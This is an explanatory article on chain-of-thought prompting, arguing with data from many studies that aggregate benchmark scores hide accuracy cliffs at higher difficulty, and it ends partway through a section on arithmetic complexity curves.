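# Chain-of-thought prompting and the performance cliffs that average benchmark scores hide

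## What is chain-of-thought prompting, and how much does it raise benchmark scores?

Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting asks a language model to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. The prompt can be an instruction, such as "think step by step", or a few worked examples before the question. The alternative, direct prompting, asks for the answer alone. On many tests of arithmetic and logic, models score much higher with CoT than with direct prompting, and larger models score higher than smaller ones. Researchers disagree about what the higher scores mean, because a model can go from nearly always right to nearly always wrong when a problem is only slightly longer or more deeply nested.

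A language model is a program that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. It writes an answer by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text. It produces a chain of thought the same way, as Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, and nothing in this process guarantees that the steps are correct. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. A model's size usually means its number of parameters, so an "8B" model has eight billion.

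A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Developers usually report an aggregate score, which is the accuracy averaged over all the questions, easy and hard alike. GSM8K, a benchmark used very often in this literature, has 1,319 test questions in grade-school mathematics, so a score of 57% means about 750 correct answers. The score doesn't show whether those were mostly the short problems.

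### One problem, answered both ways

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) named the method and illustrated it with a word problem. The problem asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The prompt first gives one solved example, about a man with five tennis balls who buys two cans of three. In the direct version, the example gives only the answer, 11. The model follows that format and gives only an answer to the apple question, 27, which is wrong. In the chain-of-thought version, the example also shows the working (two cans of three make 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11). The model then writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answers 9.

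The model has the same parameters in both runs, and only the text differs. When the model predicts the final answer in the second run, the text already contains the intermediate result 3, so only a single addition remains. Wei and colleagues suggested that the steps let a model use more computation on problems that need more of it.

On a whole benchmark, the gain from CoT is a subtraction:

gain = accuracy with CoT − accuracy with direct prompting

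The result is in percentage points, and both terms are averages over the same questions. The second term is harder to measure than it looks.

### The 2022 experiments

Training models on worked solutions was an older idea. Ling and colleagues had used written explanations of word problems in 2017, and Cobbe and colleagues, who built GSM8K, fine-tuned a model on step-by-step solutions in 2021 (fine-tuning is further training on examples of a particular task). Wei and colleagues did without training altogether. They wrote eight examples with worked steps by hand, put the same eight in front of every question on four of their five arithmetic benchmarks, and ran existing models as they were. These are some of their GSM8K results, in per cent:

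| Model | Parameters | Direct | CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7B | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| LaMDA | 8B | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| PaLM | 8B | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62B | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| LaMDA | 137B | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175B | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 540B | 17.9 | 56.9 |

The most notable result is in the last row, where prompting with eight handwritten examples slightly beat the previous GSM8K record of 55%, set by a fine-tuned GPT-3 with a second model to check its answers.

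The same examples did not help small models, which wrote fluent but illogical steps and mostly scored slightly worse. Wei and colleagues put the threshold at around 100 billion parameters and called the gain "emergent", meaning that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small models. The table does not quite support that number, since PaLM tripled its score at 62 billion. The threshold has not held for newer models either. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured a rise from 18.5% to 85.4% on GSM8K in a Llama 3.1 model with only 8 billion parameters, so parameter count alone does not explain why the small models of 2022 failed to benefit.

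The gain from CoT depends heavily on the mix of problems in the benchmark. MAWPS, an arithmetic benchmark used in the same experiments, has subsets of different difficulty. On the easiest subset, where every problem takes a single operation, PaLM 540B scored 94.1% with both direct prompting and CoT, and the largest GPT-3 slipped from 90.9% to 88.8% with CoT. On the subset with multi-step problems, with the same eight examples in the prompt, CoT raised PaLM's score from 42.2% to 94.7% and GPT-3's from 33.8% to 91.7%. Part of the difference is that a model already at 94% has little room to improve.

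Wei and colleagues also tested whether the content of the steps mattered, using LaMDA 137B on GSM8K. The model scored 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots in place of the steps and 6.1% when it wrote the steps after the answer, about the same as with direct prompting. At least in this model, neither extra tokens alone nor recalling relevant knowledge alone improved the score. The researchers also read 50 chains that led to right answers and found sound logic in all but one or two. Of 50 that led to wrong answers, 46% were almost right, with an arithmetic slip or one missing step, and the rest contained serious misunderstandings. The researchers leave open whether the network is actually reasoning.

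### Where the gain falls

The 2022 experiments also included commonsense questions, and scores rose on several of the benchmarks. Many came to expect that writing out steps would help with almost any question that takes some thought. Sprague and colleagues tested that expectation in two ways.

Sprague and colleagues searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting with direct prompting, yielding 1,218 comparisons. CoT raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy rose from 56.1% to 56.8%. Sprague and colleagues do not count this last gain as a success for CoT, because CoT uses more computation. A fair comparison would allow direct prompting the same amount, for instance by combining the direct answers to several different prompts.

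A problem is "symbolic" here if there is a natural and widely agreed formal system for expressing it, as there is for multiplying 12 by 4. A commonsense question about where along a river a cup would catch water in dry weather is not symbolic, because although someone could formalise it, there is no standard way to do so.

The researchers then ran their own tests, with 14 models on 20 datasets. These are the average accuracies by category, in per cent, with a plain instruction to think step by step and no worked examples:

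| Category | Direct | CoT | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 22.6 | 50.2 | 27.6 |
| Symbolic | 45.2 | 56.1 | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3 | 60.3 | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 | 0.9 |

("Soft reasoning" covers questions in ordinary language that need more than a simple commonsense inference, such as murder mysteries and law-school admission problems.)

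Results vary widely even within these categories. The mathematical row combines four datasets, including GSM8K, on which chain-of-thought prompting raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 58.8% to 95.8%. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the 14 models averaged about 24% with or without it, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

Much of the gain in the knowledge row comes from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and from a harder version, MMLU Pro. Sprague and colleagues split the items by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. Items with the sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain on MMLU. The test is crude, and an item's group depends partly on the model's own output, but a closer look supported the result. Some subjects that seemed unrelated to mathematics, such as business,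 also gained, and many of their questions turned out to involve calculation.

To find out how the steps helped on such problems, the researchers separated planning from execution. A model first translated each problem into a formal plan, either a short Python program or a set of logical formulas. It then answered directly from the plan, worked through the plan step by step, or passed it to an outside program that computed the answer. For many models and datasets, having a plan accounted for only a small part of the gain. Working through the plan in writing accounted for most of the rest, and the outside program did better still in most settings. These results suggest that CoT helps mainly with performing operations and keeping track of their results, though it does this less reliably than ordinary software. One would also expect more execution errors as the number of operations grows.

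*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows the same unevenness in a comparison of CoT and direct prompting on 25 tasks in two small models. CoT raised mean accuracy from 46% to 69% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 52% to 77% in Qwen 2.5 7B. It used roughly 200 tokens per question in Llama and 245 in Qwen, against about one for a direct answer. On multi-step arithmetic, accuracy rose from 0% to 66% in Llama and from 2% to 89% in Qwen. Both models did worse with CoT on two tasks, one about recommending films and one about humorous misspellings of names.

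### Steps that nobody asked for

In that comparison, Llama 3.1 8B scored 9% on GSM8K with direct prompting, while Sprague and colleagues reported 18.5%. Its score with CoT was 85% in both, so the results differ only in the baseline. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the baseline can affect the measured gain.

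Ariel and colleagues note that many models write out steps even when told to give only the answer. Of 20 published comparisons they examined, 16 did nothing to prevent this. They therefore measured two baselines. For a "requested" answer, they asked for the answer alone. For a "forced" one, they wrote the opening of the reply themselves and cut the model off after at most 16 more tokens, which is direct prompting in the strict sense. Across 29 models with publicly available weights, 43% of the requested answers on GSM8K ran past 16 tokens, and 63% of a sample of those long answers contained real reasoning steps. Even when the prompt banned showing any working, about a third of answers were still long.

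The effect on the measured gain can be large. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, ran with its built-in reasoning switched off on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. It gained 2.7 points from CoT against its requested answers and 16.0 against its forced ones. Switching from one baseline to the other also reversed which of two models gained more in about one pair in five. Even the claim that larger models gain more, the central finding of 2022, wobbles on MATH-500: it held in seven of eight model series with requested answers and in only four with forced ones. (On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks, it held in six and eight.)

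The true figure may not be 16.0, because cutting a model short can disturb its answer in other ways, but many published gains are probably too small. The broad pattern in Sprague and colleagues' results seems more reliable than the exact sizes of the gains. They checked that direct answers appeared, on average, within the first 60 characters of the reply. Ariel and colleagues themselves found a median gain of just 0.7 points on HotpotQA, where the questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages rather than calculating.

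Reasoning models are trained to produce a long chain of thought without being told to, usually by reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs). *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, describes these chains as much longer than those an ordinary model writes when prompted, and as including some self-correction. Ariel and colleagues report that users can no longer turn off reasoning in the flagship models of three leading developers. Researchers can measure the effect of CoT on an ordinary model by testing it with and without the prompt, but for a reasoning model the closest available comparison is often with a different model. Results about one kind of model do not automatically apply to the other.

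Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, tested the instruction to think step by step on both kinds of model. They used GPQA Diamond, 198 of the hard science questions mentioned above, and asked each model every question 25 times under each prompt. Compared with an instruction to answer directly, the step-by-step instruction raised the five ordinary models' average scores by between 4.4% (GPT-4o-mini, not statistically significant) and 13.5% (Gemini 2.0 Flash). Sprague and colleagues, by contrast, found no gain on GPQA, but every model in their runs scored near the level of guessing whatever the prompt, which left little to compare.

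Because Meincke and colleagues ran each question 25 times, they could also count the questions that a model got right every time. By that measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 10.1% and GPT-4o did not change significantly, while the other three ordinary models got worse, Gemini 1.5 Pro by 17.2%. A model's average score can rise even as this count falls. Suppose a model with direct prompting gets half the questions right every time and the other half wrong every time. With CoT, it gets the first half right 23 times out of 25 and the second half 8 times out of 25. Its average rises from 50% to 62%, but the share of questions it always gets right falls from 50% to zero.

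For the three reasoning models, the instruction changed scores very little (+2.9% for o3-mini, +3.1% for o4-mini and −3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash), and responses took 20–80% longer. These models write a chain of thought with or without the instruction, so the experiment measured the effect of explicitly asking for steps, not the effect of the chain itself.

### Tasks on which steps lower accuracy

CoT lowered scores on a few tasks in the comparisons above, and Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) searched for more such tasks in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*. Psychologists have found that people do worse on some tasks when they put their thinking into words. Liu and colleagues built large versions of six of these tasks for language models and found that CoT clearly hurt performance on three.

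One task used an artificial grammar. The model sees 15 strings of letters that follow a hidden set of rules and must judge whether a new string follows them too; guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% with direct prompting to 64.4% with CoT, and Claude 3 Opus's fell from 70.7% to 62.7%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did not change significantly. On a subset of the task, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 57.7%, while GPT-4o scored 94.0% answering directly. This 36.3-point gap is the paper's most quoted number, but it compares two different models, so the chain of thought may not account for all of it.

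In a second task, the model looks at a face and picks out the same person among five candidates. All six models scored lower with CoT (GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2%), although one model's drop was within the range of chance. In the third task, the model learns labels for ten vehicles over repeated passes, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicts the label for eight of the ten vehicles, and each vehicle has a unique licence plate. With direct prompting, GPT-4o labelled all ten correctly after 2.9 passes on average. With CoT it needed 12.5 passes, an increase of 331%, and often never got all ten right. It levelled off at eight because it kept reasoning its way to the general rule and missing the exceptions, even though the correct labels were already in its context. A prompt that firmly told the model to match licence plates removed the harm, so the problem was the steps the model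 wrote by default.

CoT had mixed effects or none on the other three tasks. On one set of statement pairs, it raised GPT-4o's score for judging whether the statements contradicted each other from 53.2% to 93.9%. Liu and colleagues had expected CoT to do less harm on these three tasks because people and models differ in relevant ways, such as in working memory. They chose all six tasks because verbal thinking makes people worse at them, so the results show that CoT can do real harm, but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

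Work from 2026 finds similar results for newer systems. *Look Light, Think Heavy* finds that CoT has marginal or negative effects on visual perception tasks. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, finds that extended thinking helps on questions about what a speaker really means but hurts on some questions where the model's first response was correct. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) finds that longer deliberation is associated with failure when reasoning models have to infer what other people believe. Harder questions may produce longer chains, but limiting thinking tokens reduced the problem, so length itself probably causes some of the failures.

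### From one average to a curve

All of these comparisons are between averages, which depend on the subject matter and on how the researcher obtains a direct answer. The MAWPS results show that the averages also depend on the difficulty of the items, which standard benchmarks usually don't control. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of algebra problems, objects that such benchmarks combine every source of difficulty into a single score. An expression can be hard because its brackets are deeply nested, because it contains many separate products to add up, or because each operation needs the result of the one before.

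Each of these is a complexity dimension, meaning one measurable source of difficulty. An accuracy curve plots accuracy at each level of one dimension while the others stay fixed. A performance cliff is a fall on that curve from high accuracy to near zero over a small increase in the dimension.

In the 2022 paper, Wei and colleagues asked models to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". With CoT, PaLM 540B was right about 99% of the time on two-word names, 94.8% on three-word names and 63.0% on four-word names. PaLM 62B scored about 85%, 59.6% and 13.4%. The worked examples in the prompt all had two words, so the drop may be due to both the length of the longer names and their unfamiliarity. With direct prompting, PaLM 540B was right less than 8% of the time even on two-word names, so the steps plainly helped. But a benchmark with equal numbers of each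 length would have given PaLM 62B an average score of about 53%, which wouldn't show that the model rarely got four-word names right.

Chain-of-thought prompting raises average benchmark scores, as does using a larger model. The higher average may not show how well the model would do on a problem one step longer than those in the test.

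## How can an average score rise while a cliff stays in place?

An aggregate score depends on how accurate a model is at each level of difficulty and on how many items the benchmark has at that level. Grouping the items by, say, the number of steps they need turns the score into a weighted sum:

aggregate score = (share of items at level 1 × accuracy at level 1) + (share at level 2 × accuracy at level 2) + …

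This is the ordinary average, rearranged. A level with few items has little effect on the score, however badly the model does there, and a level with no items has none.

### An invented example

Take an invented benchmark of 100 items that differ only in how many steps they need. The accuracies, in per cent, are invented too.

| Steps needed | Items | Direct | CoT | Contribution to the gain (points) |
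|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 60 | 98 | 15.2 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 95 | 19.5 |
| 6 | 20 | 10 | 90 | 16.0 |
| 12 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 35 | 85.7 | 50.7 |

With direct prompting, the score is 0.4 × 60 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 35%. With CoT, it is 0.4 × 98 + 0.3 × 95 + 0.2 × 90 + 0.1 × 0 = 85.7%. The gain is large and real, but all of it comes from items with six steps or fewer. The model fails every 12-step item with either prompt.

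CoT also makes the fall steeper. With direct prompting, accuracy is only 10% at six steps, so it can fall at most 10 more points. With CoT, it falls from 90% to zero somewhere between six and twelve steps. Real curves can be even sharper. In *Beyond Accuracy*, GPT-4o Mini solved every chain of up to four dependent operations and none with five or more.

A model that is right 86% of the time at two, four and six steps and 83% of the time at twelve could also score 85.7%. Someone who needs 12-step problems solved could use that model but not the other. The score also depends on the benchmark's mix of difficulty levels, even for the same model. Without the ten hardest items, the CoT score would be 95.2%, and with equal numbers of items at each level it would be about 71%.

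### Few hard items, and none beyond the cliff

GSM8K has few long problems. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) counts the steps in the reference solutions to the benchmark's test problems. Three quarters (994) need two to four steps, and only 63 need seven or more. A model that failed all 63 could still score 95.2%.

*RetroThinker* (2026) reports a case in which average accuracy rose while accuracy on the hardest problems barely changed. The paper presents a training method that adds retrospective reasoning to a language model for speech, and breaks down the GSM8K results by number of steps. The method raised accuracy from 23.1% to 37.9% on three-step problems and from 12.8% to 25.2% on four-step ones. On problems with six or more steps, accuracy was near zero with or without the method, and the small improvement was within the margin of error. Three- and four-step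 problems make up half of GSM8K, so gains there are enough to raise the average.

The longest problem in GSM8K needs eleven steps, so even a perfect score can't rule out a cliff at twelve. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe and colleagues aimed for problems of two to eight steps that would challenge the large models of the time without being intractable. That made sense when most models failed most of the problems, but many models now solve nearly all of them, so any cliff those models have probably lies outside the test.

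Splitting the score by number of steps can reveal a cliff only within the range that the test covers. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) splits GSM8K scores this way for three small models, whose average accuracy falls from 91.2% at one or two steps to 66.7% at seven or more. This decline is too gradual to count as a cliff, but the results don't show what would happen at fifteen steps.

In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) checked 25 popular benchmarks for both problems, regions of difficulty with too few items and regions with none. They estimated difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational testing that uses the record of who answered which questions correctly to infer how hard each question is and how able each test-taker is. For most of the benchmarks, the test-takers were 12 language models with 1.7 billion to 397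 billion parameters.

The researchers then placed each benchmark's items on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared them with an even spread. Ten of the 25 benchmarks, including MATH-500, were strongly uneven, meaning that their items would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the scale to be evenly spread. An uneven spread is fine if it matches the problems that users care about, but few people who read a leaderboard know what the spread is. Eight benchmarks had no items across a stretch of at least a tenth of the scale. The widest gap was in a set of 40 competition problems, but HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, also had a gap covering about a sixth of the scale.

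Sun and colleagues also proved that such a gap can hide progress. If a model improves only within a band of difficulty no wider than the benchmark's largest gap, then in the worst case no statistical test on the results can detect the improvement, however many times the items are rerun. A cliff is easier to notice because accuracy usually stays low on all harder items, but a gap still makes it harder to tell where the cliff begins. The researchers also scaled difficulty separately for each benchmark, so a benchmark whose items are spread evenly across its difficulty range may still contain nothing that a strong model would find hard.

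### Several kinds of difficulty at once

Item response theory ranks items by their difficulty for models, regardless of what makes them difficult. A benchmark can cover that scale evenly and still leave the cause of a failure unclear, because harder items tend to be longer, more nested and more branched at once.

Mohammadi Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila (2026), in *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension*, met this problem with computer code. They gave two models 300 short Python functions from five benchmarks, each with a specific input, and asked what value the function would return. The prompt asked for the answer alone, so the results concern direct prompting. The researchers sorted the functions into three bands, mainly by the number of independent paths through the code and by how deeply its loops and conditions are nested. The stronger model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, did as follows:

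| Complexity | Functions | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 108 | 101 | 93.52% |
| Medium | 120 | 96 | 80.00% |
| High | 72 | 38 | 52.78% |
| All | 300 | 235 | 78.33% |

The overall score is again a sum of the band scores, weighted by the bands' shares of 36%, 40% and 24%. The low and high bands account for 139 of the 235 correct answers, so the medium band has 96 correct out of 120, or 80%. The weighted sum is 0.36 × 93.52 + 0.40 × 80.00 + 0.24 × 52.78 = 78.33%.

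A model's average score changes with the benchmark's mix of functions. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 would score 85.4% on a benchmark with 60% low-, 30% medium- and 10% high-complexity functions, but 65.0% if the low and high shares were swapped. A 7-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama was less accurate in every complexity band, yet it would score 77.7% on the easier mix and appear to beat DeepSeek-Coder-V2 on the harder one.

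Existing benchmarks differ in how complex their functions are. The functions the researchers took from HumanEval, MBPP and CRUXEval included none of high complexity, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored between 85% and 89% on them. All the high-complexity functions came from LeetCode and BigCodeBench-Hard, and the model scored 65% and 47% on the functions from those two benchmarks.

An accuracy of 53% is far from zero, so the table shows no cliff, although the high band has no upper limit and could hide one. The table also doesn't show what made the hard functions hard. On average, the functions that DeepSeek-Coder-V2 got wrong had about twice the paths and nesting depth of those it got right, and more than twice the decision points and symbolic content. All four measures correlated with failure to a similar degree, and Mohammadi Esfahani and colleagues concluded that they could not single one out.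 Finding the cause requires a separate accuracy curve for each measure, for instance from a grid of sums that varies the number of digits independently of the number of operations.

### An average over different subjects

An aggregate score can also be weighted by subject. MMLU covers 57 subjects, and 78% of its 14,042 questions are outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Paquin and Jain (2026) argue in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* that MMLU's score therefore reflects fact retrieval more than reasoning.

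One study applied item response theory to about 14 million answers from 1,000 open-weight models. It then computed nine features of each question's text, such as how long a chain of reasoning operations it seems to require and how many of its words are names. These features predicted difficulty differently across subjects, which one might not expect if MMLU measured a single ability. STEM questions with more names tended to be harder, but names made no difference in other subjects. This may be because names in a STEM question add conditions to reason about, while in a history question they help a model recall the answer.

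A model chosen for its high overall MMLU score may rank lower on the STEM questions. Of the 50 models with the highest overall scores, 22% were not among the top 50 on STEM.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Paquin and Jain ran the same comparison with random sets of questions as large as the STEM set, which displaced 14.4% of the top 50, and with random groups of whole subjects, which displaced 22.4%. So a displacement of 22% is about what a random group of 19 subjects would produce. Models' estimated STEM and non-STEM abilities also correlate at 0.965, where 1 is a perfect correlation. STEM is a rough stand-in for reasoning, since college biology relies heavily on recall and formal logic counts as non-STEM. Paquin and Jain conclude that the overall score summarises most models adequately and is unrepresentative mainly of a minority tuned for reasoning. Sprague and colleagues' finding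 that CoT helped mainly on items with an equals sign is stronger evidence that MMLU mixes unlike questions.

Guessing can distort comparisons of the audit's accuracy curves. MMLU questions have four options, so a weak model is already close to the 25% that guessing would give and has little accuracy left to lose as the required reasoning gets deeper. Abler models initially seemed to lose much more than weaker ones, but Paquin and Jain found an equally strong pattern in simulated data with no such effect built in. When they included guessing in the statistical model, abler models still lost more, but only slightly.

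### Equal averages, different failures

*PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger et al., 2026) tested much newer models on puzzles about Petri nets, which engineers use to model systems like communication protocols and production lines. A Petri net consists of places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which fire by removing tokens from some places and adding tokens to others. One of the six tasks asks for the smallest number of firings that puts enough tokens in a given place. Another asks how many different arrangements of tokens the net can reach within three firings. The other four are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the net can get stuck. Each of the three difficulty levels has 1,600 questions, and random guessing would score about 25%.

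On the easy level, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol look equally good, with 96.8% and 96.4%. On the hard level they score 41.3% and 77.8%. Their results on the smallest-number-of-firings task differ even more:

| Model and reasoning effort | Easy (20–50 firings) | Medium (80–110) | Hard (140–170) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 98.5% | 74.2% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 91.8% | 81.5% | 53.2% |

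(Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers.)

These two curves cross, so which model has the higher average depends on the mix of items. With equal numbers of items at each level, GPT-5.6 Sol leads 75.5% to 60.2%. With 80% easy, 15% medium and 5% hard items, Gemini leads 90.3% to 88.3%.

Besides differing in the number of firings, the harder nets are larger and contain proportionally more irrelevant structure. In a smaller experiment, Koussios and colleagues varied the relevant and irrelevant parts separately, with both models at medium effort. Extra irrelevant structure hurt Gemini much more than GPT-5.6 Sol when the task was to decide whether a net could get stuck, but it hurt Gemini less when the task was to find the smallest number of firings. Two models can therefore fail the same hard item for different reasons.

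To test how well one overall score can represent the separate tasks, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the single combination of task scores that captures the most variation between models. That combination explained 91.7% of the variation on the easy level, 87.3% on the medium level and 78.9% on the hard level. Some of the decline may be noise, because half of the 36 model configurations scored within four points of guessing on the hard level. But noise can't explain some of the large task differences between models with similar averages. On the hard level, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at medium effort averaged 58.1% and xAI's Grok 4.6 at extra-high effort averaged 56.5%. Claude scored 26.8% on the smallest number of firings and 67.0% on counting arrangements, while Grok scored 74.0% and 27.0%.

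PetriBench provides a real counterpart to the invented example. When the researchers switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's built-in reasoning on a quarter of the questions, its accuracy fell to near the level of guessing at every difficulty. Asking for a chain of thought in the prompt didn't make up for the loss, even though the model sometimes wrote long derivations. It scored 25.7% with the request and 24.2% without, a difference within the range of chance. On the full benchmark at medium effort, the model scored 82.7% on the easy level, 52.5% on the medium level and 31.3% on the hard level. That is about 58 points above guessing on the easy level but only 6 on the hard one. Extra-high effort raised the scores to 96.4%, 90.9% and 77.8%, a gain of 14 points on the easy level and 47 on the hard one. Each increase in effort raised the overall average by roughly 30 points, but the first barely improved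 the hard level.

### The case for averages

An average can still rank models well. Across the 28 model configurations that both cover, PetriBench's overall ranking has a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used composite score (1 would mean the same order). Rankings on other benchmarks also tend to agree. In Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks is 0.73. It is almost as high for pairs from different fields (0.68) as for pairs from the same field (0.79).

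Several analyses find that benchmark scores vary mostly along one dimension. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found that a single component explained 79.4% of the variation across twelve benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% across ten benchmarks and 156 models. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the first component reaches 90%, though with only five benchmarks and 19 models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a similar result for 39 benchmarks.

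The weighted sum helps explain this agreement. If one model is more accurate than another at every level, as DeepSeek-Coder-V2 was, it gets the higher score whatever the weights. Changing the weights can reverse the order only if each model is more accurate at some levels, which is less likely when one model is much stronger overall.

Part of the agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the main factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variation fell by about 15 percentage points from 74.5%. Zhu also tried to predict each benchmark's scores from the others. With the best-fitting statistical methods, several factors predicted the scores somewhat better than one did, but with another family of methods a single factor predicted them better.

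A more basic limit is that a correlation reflects the order of the models, not how accurate any of them is. If every model scored zero on the 12-step items, those items would not affect the ranking. Two benchmarks could then rank the models identically even though every model had a cliff.

Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, makes a broader case against benchmarks, concluding that their scores are not a reliable guide to general cognitive capabilities. Fodor argues, among other things, that test questions leak into training data and that few developers check whether a high score predicts success on real tasks. Agreement between benchmarks can't fully answer these objections, since the benchmarks may share the same faults. Still, four of Zhu's twelve benchmarks imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use, and they correlate with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other.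 That would be surprising if academic scores carried no information about general capability.

A developer can publish part of the curve alongside the average. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) recommends ranking the items by difficulty and reporting accuracy for each quarter. This would expose many weak spots, but quarters can be too coarse to show others. In GSM8K, the hardest quarter consists of the problems with five or more steps, and over half of those need exactly five. A model could fail every problem with seven or more steps and still get 81% of that quarter right.

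## What happens when one kind of difficulty is varied at a time?

Researchers can find out which kind of difficulty makes a model fail by generating problems in which only one kind increases at a time. Patil, Kumar and colleagues did this for arithmetic and algebra in *Beyond Accuracy*. They found that performance fell steeply for most of the kinds of difficulty they tested, and concluded that one of these falls reflects a built-in limit of today's models. The falls are probably real, but the study's design leaves uncertain what causes them and exactly how difficult the problems must be before they occur.

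### Nine ways to make a problem harder

A program generates the problems, and the researchers can make them harder by changing one number in its settings. SymPy, software for exact symbolic mathematics, then solves each problem. If SymPy finds no clean, finite answer within 12 seconds, the program discards the problem and generates another.

Patil and colleagues varied nine dimensions in this way, aiming each time to keep the other eight at their lowest level:

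| Dimension | Range | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a plain sum | 3 to 376 numbers | 3 + 2 + 6 |
| Nesting depth | 1 to 8 levels | 3 + 7 × (6 + 5 × (2 + 5 × (3 + 3 × 4))) |
| Type of operation | 12 types, from negation to powers | 21 / 3 |
| Parallel products | 2 to 200 products | 3 × 2 + 6 × 5 |
| Operations per branch | 0 to 30 in each of two branches | 2 × (9 + 9 × (2 + 2 + 8 + …)) |
| Number of solution methods | 8 types of problem | 3x + 6 = −9 (one method) |
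| Repeated terms | 5 to 300 terms | 7 + 7 + 7 + 7 + 7 |
| Chained steps | 1 to 12 steps | (2 + 3 + 5 − 5 + 3) × 3 + … |
| Digits per number | 1 to 15 digits | 3 × 2 |

The researchers describe the parallel products as a test of working memory because, in their view, a model must hold all the products before adding them. The repeated terms test counting. Adding sevens is easy, but the model has to keep track of how many there are. To check that the arithmetic itself isn't the obstacle, a matching set of problems has the same answers but uses powers, which require no counting. In a chain, each operation applies to the result of the one before, and the program keeps that running result between −50,000 and 500,000.

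Five of the seven models have openly available weights: Llama 3 8B, Ministral 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V3. The other two, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are commercial. The paper gives the models' sizes as 8 to 235 billion parameters, although DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion in total. Every model received the same instruction to solve the problem step by step and put the final answer on its own line. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen, to zero. They report using 50 problems at each level, and they accepted any answer within 0.5% or 0.05 of the correct value.

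### The curves

On the sums of products, all seven models scored 100% at every level up to 12 products and zero at every level from 30 to 200. Llama 3 8B failed at the same levels as Qwen3 235B, which has about 30 times as many parameters.

Models failed much sooner on chains of dependent steps. GPT-4o Mini fell from 100% at four steps to 0% at five and did not recover on longer chains. Most of the other models also scored 100% up to four steps and began to fail at five or six. Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V3 lasted longest, with some correct answers at up to nine steps, but no model solved any chain of 12.

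The models separated more gradually on nested expressions. Every model scored 100% up to depth four. At depth five, Llama 3 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku fell to 67%, and at depth six only GPT-4o Mini, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 235B still solved any problems. Qwen3 235B scored 67% at depth seven and 17% at depth eight, where all the others scored zero. On the two-branch problems, Llama 3 8B had already fallen to 17% with three operations per branch, and every model scored at or near zero from 12 operations onwards.

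Counting separated the models most. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 100% at every level up to 300 repeated terms, while Llama 3 8B failed from 25 terms onward. GPT-4o Mini dropped to zero, scored 100% at 100 terms, and then returned to zero. Patil and colleagues think that Claude recognised the repeated addition as multiplication and that GPT-4o Mini did so only occasionally. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model has to know how many terms there are before it can multiply. GPT-4o Mini might simply have guessed that there were 100 terms, which is a natural guess and would be right for every problem at that level.

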